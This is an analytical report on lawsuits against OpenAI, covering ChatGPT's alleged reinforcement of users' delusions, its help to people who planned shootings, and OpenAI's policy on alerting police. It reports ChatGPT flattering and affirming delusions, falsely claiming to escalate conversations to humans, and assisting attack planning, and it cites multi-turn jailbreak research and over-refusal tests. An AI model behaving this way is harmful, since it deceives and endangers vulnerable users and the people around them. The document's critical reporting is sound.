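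- Soelberg said that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him through his car's air vents. ChatGPT replied that it believed him and that his mother's involvement would make the betrayal worse.
- He suspected that a printer in the house was spying on him. ChatGPT suggested that he disconnect it and watch how his mother reacted, and said her anger fit someone "protecting a surveillance asset".
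- He uploaded a receipt from a Chinese restaurant. ChatGPT found symbols in it that it linked to his mother and a demon.
- He asked for an assessment of his mental state. ChatGPT produced a report that put his risk of delusion near zero.

The printer exchange is probably the most damaging. Most people would be annoyed if someone unplugged their printer, so ChatGPT had proposed a test that an innocent woman was likely to fail. The mental health report did a different kind of harm, because it gave Soelberg a document he could cite to anyone who told him he was ill.

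This is very strong evidence that ChatGPT deepened his delusion, but not that it caused his illness. The link between the delusion and the killing remains an inference, because the published chats contain no discussion of killing his mother and most people with paranoid delusions never attack anyone.

#### The lawsuit and OpenAI's reply

Adams's estate sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, in San Francisco on December 11, 2025. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* noted that the suit extended chatbot litigation from suicide to violence against others. The estate alleges that ChatGPT taught Soelberg to trust nobody but itself and told him that delivery drivers, police officers and friends were working against him. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of GPT-4o safety testing into a week, and that Microsoft approved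 the release knowing this. The estate seeks damages and an order requiring stronger safeguards.

OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was training ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm conversations down and guide people toward real-world support. It had earlier told the Journal that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. The Journal found one such suggestion in the public chats, which was to contact emergency services about the supposed poisoning. Following that advice could have led him to a doctor, but in giving it ChatGPT also treated the poisoning as real.

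The full chat log could settle some of this. The estate says that OpenAI refused to hand it over, so both sides have been arguing in public from the chats Soelberg chose to post. He may have left out replies that challenged him, or replies that were worse than the ones he posted.

OpenAI's own statements may be a bigger problem for it. On August 4, 2025, the day before police found the bodies, the company wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". This shows that OpenAI knew of the problem before the Soelberg case drew wide attention to it, though the statement came too late to warn Soelberg or his mother.

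No verdict or settlement had been reported as of early December 2026. Soelberg's own estate filed a separate federal suit in December 2025, which treats him as another victim of the chatbot. Several of the same attorneys general cited the killing in a letter to OpenAI that month, but no news report on the eight states' complaints says that the complaints cite it.

### Other people who say ChatGPT fed their delusions

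#### People with no known history

The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian in his late forties, is the best-documented support for the claim that ChatGPT can cause a delusion in a healthy person. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) on his behalf, he had used ChatGPT for emails and other routine work for nearly two years without problems. In May 2025 he asked it about the number pi. Over the next three weeks and some 300 hours, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's computers.

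Hill and Freedman (2025) read the whole conversation for *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* in the *New York Times*. Brooks had asked more than 50 times whether the idea was real, and ChatGPT kept assuring him it was. He stopped believing it after he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly wrong. But when the reporters gave Gemini and Claude the conversation already in progress, both continued much as ChatGPT had, so the fault was not unique to OpenAI.

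Brooks may not have had a delusion in the strict sense, since he kept looking for contrary evidence and gave up the belief when he found it, which deluded people typically don't do. But a psychiatrist who read parts of the log for the *Times* saw signs of mania with psychotic features. Brooks may have been a healthy man whom ChatGPT persistently misinformed, or a man having a first episode of illness.

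Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the same conversation with software that OpenAI had helped to develop. In a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages, more than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks. OpenAI therefore had a tool that could have detected the problem. Adler also found that ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for review, much as it had falsely told Zane Shamblin that a human was taking over.

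Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, concerns a more serious illness. Irwin, who is autistic but had no earlier diagnosis of mental illness, came to believe he had found a way to travel faster than light. He spent 63 days in hospital between May and August 2025. His mother later asked ChatGPT what had gone wrong, and it apologized for failing to interrupt a possible manic episode. The apology made headlines but is very weak evidence, because a chatbot that agrees too readily will also agree that it was at fault. The earlier messages telling Irwin he was well are much stronger evidence.

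Rita Chesterton, a 49-year-old from Pennsylvania, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in March 2026 over psychiatric problems and delusions that she attributes to prolonged use of ChatGPT. NJBIZ describes the suit in *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*.

#### People who were already ill

A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into the intense delusions he described to it and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. His history makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT made him ill, but it also makes the replies harder to defend if his messages showed signs of the illness, as he alleges.

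#### Harm to other people

In some suits, someone other than the person with the alleged delusion is seeking damages. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a suit by a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used GPT-4o to write false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports on a November 2026 suit alleging that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder.

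Lawyers may be using "delusion" loosely here. Her alleged delusions were that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce. Either belief could be true, and ChatGPT had only her account. A chatbot can more easily recognize a delusion when the belief is implausible, such as that there are demons in a restaurant receipt.

### What clinicians have found

The most careful published case report supports the claim that ChatGPT can trigger a delusion in a person at risk. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta, Raghavan and Sarma, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman, never previously psychotic, who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through GPT-4o. Her doctors had the chat logs, in which ChatGPT first told her that it could not replace her brother, then became more encouraging as she persisted. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medicine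 but relapsed three months later. She had also gone without sleep before the first episode and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

Other clinicians describe a similar mix of causes. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people in hospital that year with psychosis involving AI, and that many had other risks such as drug use, job loss or a mood disorder. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls, Levin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 cases, mostly from news reports, in which people had delusions but showed little sign of the hallucinations and disordered thinking common in schizophrenia. News reports are a poor sample because journalists look for strange stories and rarely see medical records.

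*Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026) avoids that problem by using health records. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Some other patients seemed to have benefited, for instance by finding company.

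Thirty-eight in 54,000 is fewer than one in a thousand. The true number is probably higher, because a note mentions a chatbot only if the patient brings it up or the clinician asks, and most of the records date from before the subject became well known. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that any of the 38 would have been better off without a chatbot.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta, Agnew et al., 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. About 16% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots contributed false beliefs of their own by presenting themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. These claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. The sample was small and included only people who reported harm,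 so the study shows what delusional conversations look like but not how many users have them.

No one has done the first study in the table, which would follow healthy users and non-users over time, so the claim that ChatGPT causes delusions in healthy people still rests on a few individual histories like Brooks's.

### Whether a healthy person could be led into a delusion

Theory suggests that a chatbot could reinforce delusions even in a perfectly rational user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum (2026) modeled such a user, who updates her beliefs by the laws of probability. Suppose she starts out 10% sure of an idea and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the idea is true as if it is false. Each agreeing reply then doubles the odds, so five replies raise them from 1:9 to 32:9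 and leave her 78% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, those replies gave her no evidence for the idea.

Two obvious remedies did not fully work in the model. Some simulated users still spiraled into false certainty when the chatbot could state only true facts, because it could choose facts that supported their beliefs. Some also spiraled when they knew the chatbot might be flattering them. Real people encounter disagreement from friends and at work, so the result shows that this can happen, not that it is likely.

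Experiments on people have found a mild version of the effect. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) describes experiments in which more than 3,000 people discussed political subjects with chatbots. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain. However, overconfidence about a subject like gun control is much less severe than a delusion such as believing that one's mother is a spy.

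### Tests with simulated patients

Researchers have tested how chatbots respond to delusions, as they have with suicide, by writing the user's half of the conversation. In the largest early test, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung, Dalmasso, Foschini and colleagues ran eight models through 16 scenarios of 12 messages each. In each scenario, the simulated user became steadily more delusional, for example believing they were a messiah or that the AI loved them, and finally asked for help with something harmful.

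The models averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (adds to it). They suggested getting help in only about a third of the messages where it was appropriate, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never did. They did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion. Claude Sonnet 4 performed best and Gemini 2.5 Flash worst, so a company's choices affect how its model responds to delusions.

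Shen, Hamati, Donohue and colleagues tested three versions of ChatGPT in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Psychotic Prompts* (2025). They wrote 79 messages that a psychotic person might send and paired each with a similar ordinary message. Clinicians rated every version's replies to the psychotic messages as less appropriate than its replies to the ordinary ones, and the free version did worst. The free version matters most for a claim that OpenAI misled the public, because anyone can use it.

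Both tests used short conversations, unlike those in the lawsuits. *'AI Psychosis' in Context* (Nicholls et al., 2026) tested the effect of length by presenting five models with the same delusional user after different amounts of previous conversation. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast gave riskier replies, which tended to get worse as the history grew. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were much safer and often used the history to recognize that something was wrong. Long conversations therefore don't necessarily make a chatbot less safe, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 handled them well.

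OpenAI's own tests suggest that the improvement came late. In its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations, the company scored the updated GPT-5 at 92% on difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and other serious symptoms. The version released that August had scored 27%, far worse than it did on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI made the test hard, so users would have seen a lower failure rate. Even so, it offered the August version as a replacement for GPT-4o for two months after acknowledging that GPT-4o missed signs of delusion. The states could probably make more use of the 27% score than of any other published figure on delusions.

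### The attorneys general's letter of December 2025

On December 9, 2025, two days before Adams's estate sued, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The signers included the attorneys general of Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia. ConsumerAffairs contrasted the letter with an August letter from 44 attorneys general, which raised concerns about children but made no specific demands. WJBC reported that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI, had also written to the company in September.

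The December letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General, links chatbots to six deaths. Four involved ChatGPT: those of Soelberg, Adams, Adam Raine and a 35-year-old Florida man whom police shot. The other two involved chatbots from Meta and Character.AI. The attorneys general relied mostly on press reports for these cases, so the letter adds official weight but little new evidence.

Its definition of a delusional output is also far wider than the medical definition of a delusion. It covers any output that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", such as a wrong train time or output that makes the chatbot seem human. If the eight complaints use the word in the same way, a court could find that ChatGPT produced delusional outputs without finding that anyone had a delusion.

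The letter made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by January 16, 2026. They included:

- safety tests for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and recalls of products that can't be fixed
- audits by outside experts, who could publish their findings without the company's approval
- a permanent on-screen warning, and direct notice to users exposed to harmful outputs
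- separation of decisions about safety from decisions about revenue

Testing and recalls would probably do the most good. A warning label would have done little for Soelberg, who trusted ChatGPT more than the people around him. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the letter and that it shared the attorneys general's concerns. Matthew Platkin, who signed the letter for New Jersey, left office soon afterward and now represents Chesterton.

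The letter helps the states show that OpenAI had formal notice of the problem ten months before they sued. But OpenAI can also quote it, because the attorneys general wrote that training on users' ratings can make a chatbot more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". That is close to the company's own account of what went wrong with GPT-4o, and hard to reconcile with the later charge that it set out to manipulate its users.

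## Helping to plan violence

All eight states allege that ChatGPT helped people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings, but news reports on their complaints do not name a specific attack. The two best-documented cases are the shootings at Florida State University in April 2025 and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. ChatGPT answered questions from the accused gunman in the Florida case. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting and did not tell the police. The evidence against OpenAI is stronger in the Canadian case because the company has admitted the main facts.

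The states' reported allegations more closely resemble the Florida case, because they concern what ChatGPT told users, not whether OpenAI should have called the police. The complaints also describe some of ChatGPT's safeguards as easy to get around, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

### Four kinds of involvement

"Helping to plan violence" could mean anything from giving a building's opening hours to urging someone to kill. It helps to separate giving out public facts, helping with a plan, encouraging the attacker and failing to warn the police, because a defense against one of these accusations may not work against another.

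Much of the information an attacker might ask for is public, so OpenAI can argue that a search engine would have given the same answer, and that refusing would inconvenience many harmless people without stopping a determined attacker. It used this defense in January 2025, after a soldier who had asked ChatGPT about explosives blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. To overcome it, a plaintiff has to show that the rest of the conversation revealed the purpose of the question. This standard is fair because ChatGPT bases each reply on the conversation so far.

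Helping with a plan means fitting information to a particular attack, for example by comparing possible targets. The public availability of the facts matters much less here, because the attacker also gets help choosing and combining them. Intent is the harder problem for plaintiffs. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that case, that it meant to help criminals. OpenAI bans the use of ChatGPT for violence and would not concede that. Plaintiffs therefore tend to argue that the company designed its product carelessly, which doesn't require proving intent.

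A chatbot's encouragement can be dangerous even if it includes no practical information. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that this was his purpose, and it had called this "very wise". American law protects even speech that advocates violence, unless the speaker means to cause imminent crime and is likely to succeed. That test is hard to apply to software, which has no intentions in the legal sense. OpenAI's simplest reply is that its chat logs contain no such encouragement. The published chats from the Connecticut murder-suicide, for instance, don't show ChatGPT urging Stein-Erik Soelberg to attack his mother.

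The allegation that OpenAI's employees failed to warn the police does not depend on ChatGPT having given a harmful reply. Plaintiffs must prove what the employees knew and that they had a legal duty to act. American law does not usually require people to report a danger they did not create. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect the likely victim of a dangerous patient. OpenAI can argue that it is not a therapist and that its users rarely name a victim.

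The eight states' deception claims depend more on what OpenAI told the public than on whether it had a duty to warn. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that human reviewers looked at conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and that it "may" refer imminent threats to the police. If OpenAI almost never referred such threats, a court could find that the statement misled parents, although OpenAI promised little by writing "may".

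### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men and wounded six other people near the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student there, with murder and attempted murder. *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (Michigan Public, April 2026) reported that more than 200 AI messages were in evidence in the case and that Ikner's trial would begin on October 19.

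#### The chat logs

State authorities say that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about when and where on campus a shooting would produce the most victims, and about which gun and ammunition to use (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI says these were factual answers that anyone could find "broadly across public sources", according to Engadget's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged 'exploitation of users'*.

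Which description is right depends on how Ikner phrased and ordered his questions. A student might ask when the union is busiest only to avoid a queue, but Florida news outlets that obtained the logs reported that Ikner also asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university. If he asked both in the same conversation, ChatGPT should have treated the question about crowds as alarming.

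The College Fix describes a similar split among commentators. Some say ChatGPT should have noticed the warning signs, while others say Ikner asked hundreds of questions about basic facts. Both can be true, because a few dangerous questions are still dangerous even if hundreds of ordinary ones make them harder to notice.

OpenAI has weakened its own defense. In June 2026, when a group of states opened an investigation into possible harm to users, the company said its models had repeatedly encouraged the accused gunmen in two shootings to seek real-world support, including from mental health professionals, according to PBS. That is to ChatGPT's credit, but it suggests that the conversations contained signs of trouble and went beyond neutral factual questions.

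#### The criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on April 21, 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT was an accomplice because it gave specific advice on weapons, timing and location, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). State prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI about how it trains its models to handle users who threaten to harm themselves or others. Uthmeier said he was considering whether the company could be criminally liable. The investigation was ongoing when Florida filed its civil suit on June 1, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

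The comparison with a human accomplice is legally weak because an accomplice normally has to know about the crime and want it to happen. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about Ikner's conversations before the shooting, and Florida can't charge ChatGPT because it isn't a person. Prosecutors would probably need to show that OpenAI's managers ignored a known risk so recklessly that their conduct was itself a crime. The subpoenas about training could produce evidence of that and also help the civil cases, where the standard of proof is lower.

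#### The civil suits

The widow of one of the men killed sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, blaming ChatGPT for advising the gunman on how to carry out the attack. Another federal suit, filed in July, alleges that ChatGPT both assisted and encouraged the shooting. Encouragement is a much more serious charge, and the exchanges made public so far provide little support for it.

Florida's civil suit, separate from those of the eight states, also relies on the shooting. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's conduct "aided and abetted" mass shooters. The Miami Herald's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* reports that the suit also cites attacks in other states by people who allegedly got information from ChatGPT. But the 83-page complaint draws largely on news articles and other public reports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The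 original logs are much better evidence than the complaint's account of them.

OpenAI's spokesperson Kate Waters said in April, "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime". The company also says it gave police information about the account after the shooting. Its best argument in court is probably about causation. A plaintiff will have to show that ChatGPT's answers made the attack more likely or more deadly, which is hard because Ikner was a student at the university and could have seen for himself when the union was busy.

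News reports do not connect the eight complaints to this shooting, though it would be an obvious example of the mass shootings they mention.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northeastern British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself.

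#### What OpenAI saw

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* reported ten days after the shooting that the company's automated monitoring had flagged the account after several days of messages describing gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. The company said the messages had not shown an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, which was its standard for contacting the police.

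After the police named Van Rootselaar, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account despite the ban. The police still did not know about her messages to ChatGPT.

OpenAI may have applied its standard correctly when it decided not to report her. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so the danger in June was probably not imminent. The standard itself was the bigger mistake. It works when someone writes that he is loading a gun, but a school attack can take months to develop, and someone who discusses one in June may still be dangerous the following winter.

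#### The lawsuits

The family of a girl critically wounded in the attack sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026. In April, other families sued in California, where the company is based. They argue that OpenAI knew about the danger eight months before the attack and failed to warn the police.

In early September, lawyers announced 30 more suits on behalf of witnesses to the shooting. David Eby, the province's premier, blamed the suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, which he called inexcusable, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province already intended to join the litigation, so Eby wasn't a neutral observer.

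British Columbia filed its own suit in California on September 21. Niki Sharma, the provincial attorney general, announced it in a statement (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). The province accuses the company of failing to warn the police about Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT (Blake, 2026, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Role in Deadly Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*). It asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) polices the town.

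The police already knew Van Rootselaar. Officers had gone to the family's home several times over concerns about her mental health, and had once taken guns from the house, which they later returned to their owner. This history makes OpenAI's silence look worse, because officers would have had good reason to take a warning about violent messages seriously. But their earlier visits had not led to lasting action, so it is less certain that a warning would have prevented the violence. The plaintiffs will need evidence of what the police would have done in June 2025.

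The legal duty is also uncertain. The ruling in *Tarasoff* concerned a therapist and a particular woman, and California has since limited therapists' liability mostly to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. OpenAI will argue that it had less reason than a therapist to foresee this attack, and no particular victim to protect. The families can answer that a dozen employees discussed the account and some thought the police should know. That is unusually strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable, whatever the court decides about duty.

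The eight states sued three weeks after British Columbia did, but news reports do not say whether any of their complaints cites Tumbler Ridge. The Tumbler Ridge case would help the states most if they could show that OpenAI was telling the public its monitoring worked while its staff were arguing that the monitoring had failed.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI wrote to Canada's government on February 26, 2026, that it had loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer had to discuss a target, a method and a time before the company could treat them as a possible risk. OpenAI also said it had brought in mental health and behavior experts to help with difficult cases, would set up a direct contact for the Canadian police, and would get better at detecting banned users who return. The company acknowledged it would have reported Van Rootselaar's account under the new rules.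 In April, Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

These admissions do not settle the lawsuits, because a company can improve a rule without having broken the law under the old one. American courts also generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove earlier carelessness, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. But OpenAI adopted the broader criteria within weeks of the shooting, which is a clear sign that it could have used a broader standard earlier.

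### When a company should alert the police

Warnings can save lives because many attackers reveal their plans. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings in the United States, 1966 to 2019* (Peterson, Erickson, Knapp and Densley, 2021) examined 170 mass shooters and found that nearly half had told someone of their plans beforehand. Some of them may have been asking for help. People now tell chatbots things they might once have told a friend, and a chatbot company that sees a message about a planned attack may be the only one able to act on it.

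The federal Stored Communications Act allows, but does not oblige, the services it covers to give messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The law's emphasis on emergencies may help explain why OpenAI chose a standard based on imminence.

#### False alarms

Attackers are so rare that even accurate software would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose 10 of every 100 million users are planning an attack, and the software catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag about 100,000 harmless people to find the nine attackers. If human reviewers then cleared 99.9% of the harmless people and kept all nine attackers, the police would still receive about 100 false reports, or about 11 for each real one.

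A company that reports more people to the police will sometimes cause the harm it is trying to prevent, because a false report may bring armed officers to the home of a novelist, an angry teenager or someone in the middle of a psychotic episode. About one in five people shot dead by American police had a known mental illness, according to the *Washington Post*'s database.

#### Privacy and silence

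Users who expect to be reported may also stop talking. They would then lose any help they were getting, and the company would have less warning. Some evidence for this comes from therapy. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compared American states before and after they adopted laws on therapists' duty to warn, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. A likely explanation is that some dangerous patients kept quiet or avoided treatment, and that some therapists avoided dangerous patients.

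This finding is a reason for caution about a broad reporting law, but it applies only partly to ChatGPT. A therapist can treat a patient who admits to violent thoughts, while ChatGPT may offer only a sympathetic reply and a phone number, so less is lost if a dangerous user stops confiding in ChatGPT than if he stops seeing a therapist. On the other hand, ChatGPT has far more users than all therapists have patients, and most users who describe violent thoughts will never act on them.

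The case for reporting a user is strongest when trained reviewers have read the conversation, believe the user may hurt someone, and think the account dangerous enough to ban. Van Rootselaar's account met at least the last condition, and some reviewers evidently thought it met the others. Reporting every account banned for violent content would go too far, since people also lose accounts over fiction and bad jokes. But banning someone who seems dangerous without considering whether anyone else should know is a poor compromise, because the company can no longer see what the person writes and the ban does nothing to reduce the danger.

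#### How often OpenAI reports users

The public cannot yet judge whether OpenAI's threshold for warning the police is too high or too low. The company's transparency reports have counted government requests for user data, which are different from the warnings it sends to the police on its own initiative. A useful report would give the number of warnings, the number of accounts reviewers considered but did not report, and what the police found.

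OpenAI does publish figures on child sexual abuse material, which federal law requires it to report. In the first half of 2025 it sent 75,027 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for them. So the company can report users in large numbers when the law defines what it must report. Threats of violence are harder to define because the same sentence can be a plan, a joke or a line from a screenplay.

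### Tests with simulated attackers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN ran the most relevant public test in late 2025. For *Killer Apps* (2026), researchers posed as teenage boys planning attacks such as school shootings, assassinations and bombings, and questioned ten popular chatbots. The fictional boys first seemed troubled, then asked about past violence, and finally about possible targets and weapons.

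On average, the chatbots assisted about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in only 12% of cases. The results varied greatly between companies:

| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% of replies |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% |
| ChatGPT | Assisted in 61% |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in 54% |
| Claude | Refused in 68% |

ChatGPT did better than average but still helped with more than half of the requests. The differences between companies are bad for OpenAI because they show that a popular chatbot can refuse far more of these requests. They also weaken the argument that refusing is pointless when the facts are public. Some of the help was public information, such as a map of a school, but the boy asking for it had already shown an interest in school violence.

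OpenAI called the test's methods flawed and misleading, and said it had since updated its model. Like the campaign group's figures on self-harm, the 61% comes from scenarios written to expose failures, so it doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT helps real attackers. The test may have been easier than real life in one respect, because the fictional boys were fairly open about what they wanted, and a real attacker who hides his purpose would be harder to detect.

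Other research supports the states' allegation that users can get around some safeguards. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han, Steneker and colleagues had people try to obtain harmful answers from models with added protections. People who could spread their attempt over several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time, while automated single-message attacks on the same defenses succeeded less than 10% of the time. The study did not test ChatGPT, and it covered many kinds of harmful request besides violence. But it shows that a model's refusal to answer one shocking question is weak evidence of safety.

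Companies can also make chatbots refuse too much. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright, while GPT-4 refused far fewer. A chatbot that refused questions because they contained alarming words would have turned away many programmers and crime writers, and might still have told Ikner when the student union was busy.

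## Risks to older users

News reports on the eight complaints do not name any older person whom ChatGPT harmed. The clearest reference to older people is Arkansas's request for a higher penalty when a violation hurts an older or disabled person. Some older users are probably at risk, especially those with cognitive impairment. But the evidence is much thinner than for teenagers, and the states are not known to rely on it.

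### What each state says about older people

The eight suits fall into three groups on this subject:

- **Arkansas** asks for an extra penalty. Stan reports the amount but no incident involving an older user.
- **Iowa and West Virginia** refer to vulnerable people in general. Iowa accuses ChatGPT of "preying on the vulnerable", in the Associated Press's summary, but the two individual cases that Opsahl found in its petition concern teenagers. Schulz describes West Virginia's concern as vulnerable users "like children".
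- **Arizona, Idaho, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska** have made no reported allegation about older people.

The complaints are long and share much of their text, so some may discuss older users in passages that no reporter quoted. But the attorneys general clearly didn't want to lead with older users. At the joint press conference, JB McCuskey introduced himself and his three colleagues as parents of young children, according to the News and Sentinel's *West Virginia joins seven states suing OpenAI over alleged risks to children* (2026).

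The states had already used "vulnerable" broadly in their earlier dealings with OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025), which announced that Iowa had joined the multistate letter of December 2025, mentioned harm "particularly affecting vulnerable populations". A court can't award a higher penalty on such a general description, because it needs to know which people the law protects.

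### How state law defines older and disabled consumers

Arkansas's Deceptive Trade Practices Act treats anyone aged 60 or over as an older person. It also protects disabled people of any age, including those with a serious mental impairment. A 25-year-old with severe bipolar disorder might qualify as disabled, and the known cases involving suicide and delusions include far more young and middle-aged adults with mental illness than people over 60. The Act's extra penalty could therefore apply mostly to users under 60.

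Kansas law similarly allows an extra penalty of up to $10,000 for a violation against a "protected consumer", a group that includes people aged 60 or over, disabled people, veterans and members of the military. Kansas sued under the act that contains this provision, but news reports don't say whether it asked for the extra penalty.

Iowa's consumer fraud law allows an extra penalty of up to $5,000 for a violation against an older person. Judges consider whether the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was directed at an older person, and whether age, poor health or impaired understanding made that person more vulnerable. OpenAI could argue that it addressed its safety claims to the general public, and many of them to parents.

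Iowa's attorney general recently used the provision in a suit against General Motors, which sought up to $40,000 per violation plus increased penalties for violations against older people, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The petition, the Iowa Attorney General's *State of Iowa v. General Motors LLC and OnStar, LLC* (2026), accuses the company of secretly collecting and selling data about drivers in general, not older drivers specifically. A request for the higher penalty can therefore be a routine part of a consumer suit, so Arkansas's request is weak evidence that the state has found older victims of ChatGPT.

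Idaho's law is less useful to its attorney general. It lets people who are disabled or aged 62 or over claim at least $15,000 when they sue for themselves, but only if they have suffered a serious loss, such as losing a home or retirement savings. A death or a delusion would not obviously qualify.

News reports mention no extra penalty for older victims in the Nebraska, Arizona, Montana or West Virginia suits. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that Nebraska wants $50,000 per violation under its law on the design of online services for minors, the largest penalty reported in that state's suit.

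These age limits are arbitrary for people near the cutoffs. The man who poisoned himself with a salt substitute after consulting ChatGPT was 60, old enough for the Arkansas and Kansas provisions but not for Idaho's.

### What the extra penalty is worth

Suppose an Arkansas court finds 1,000 violations, of which 100 harmed older or disabled people, and imposes the maximum for each:

| | Calculation | Amount |
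|---|---|---|
| Basic penalty | 1,000 × $10,000 | $10 million |
| Extra penalty | 100 × $10,000 | $1 million |
| Total | | $11 million |

The extra penalty adds 10% to the total in this example. It could at most double the total, if every violation had harmed an older or disabled person.

The method of counting violations could change the total by much more. Suppose OpenAI published one false statement about safety and 300,000 Arkansans read it. The maximum basic penalty would be $10,000 if the statement counts as one violation, but $3 billion if each reader counts as a separate violation.

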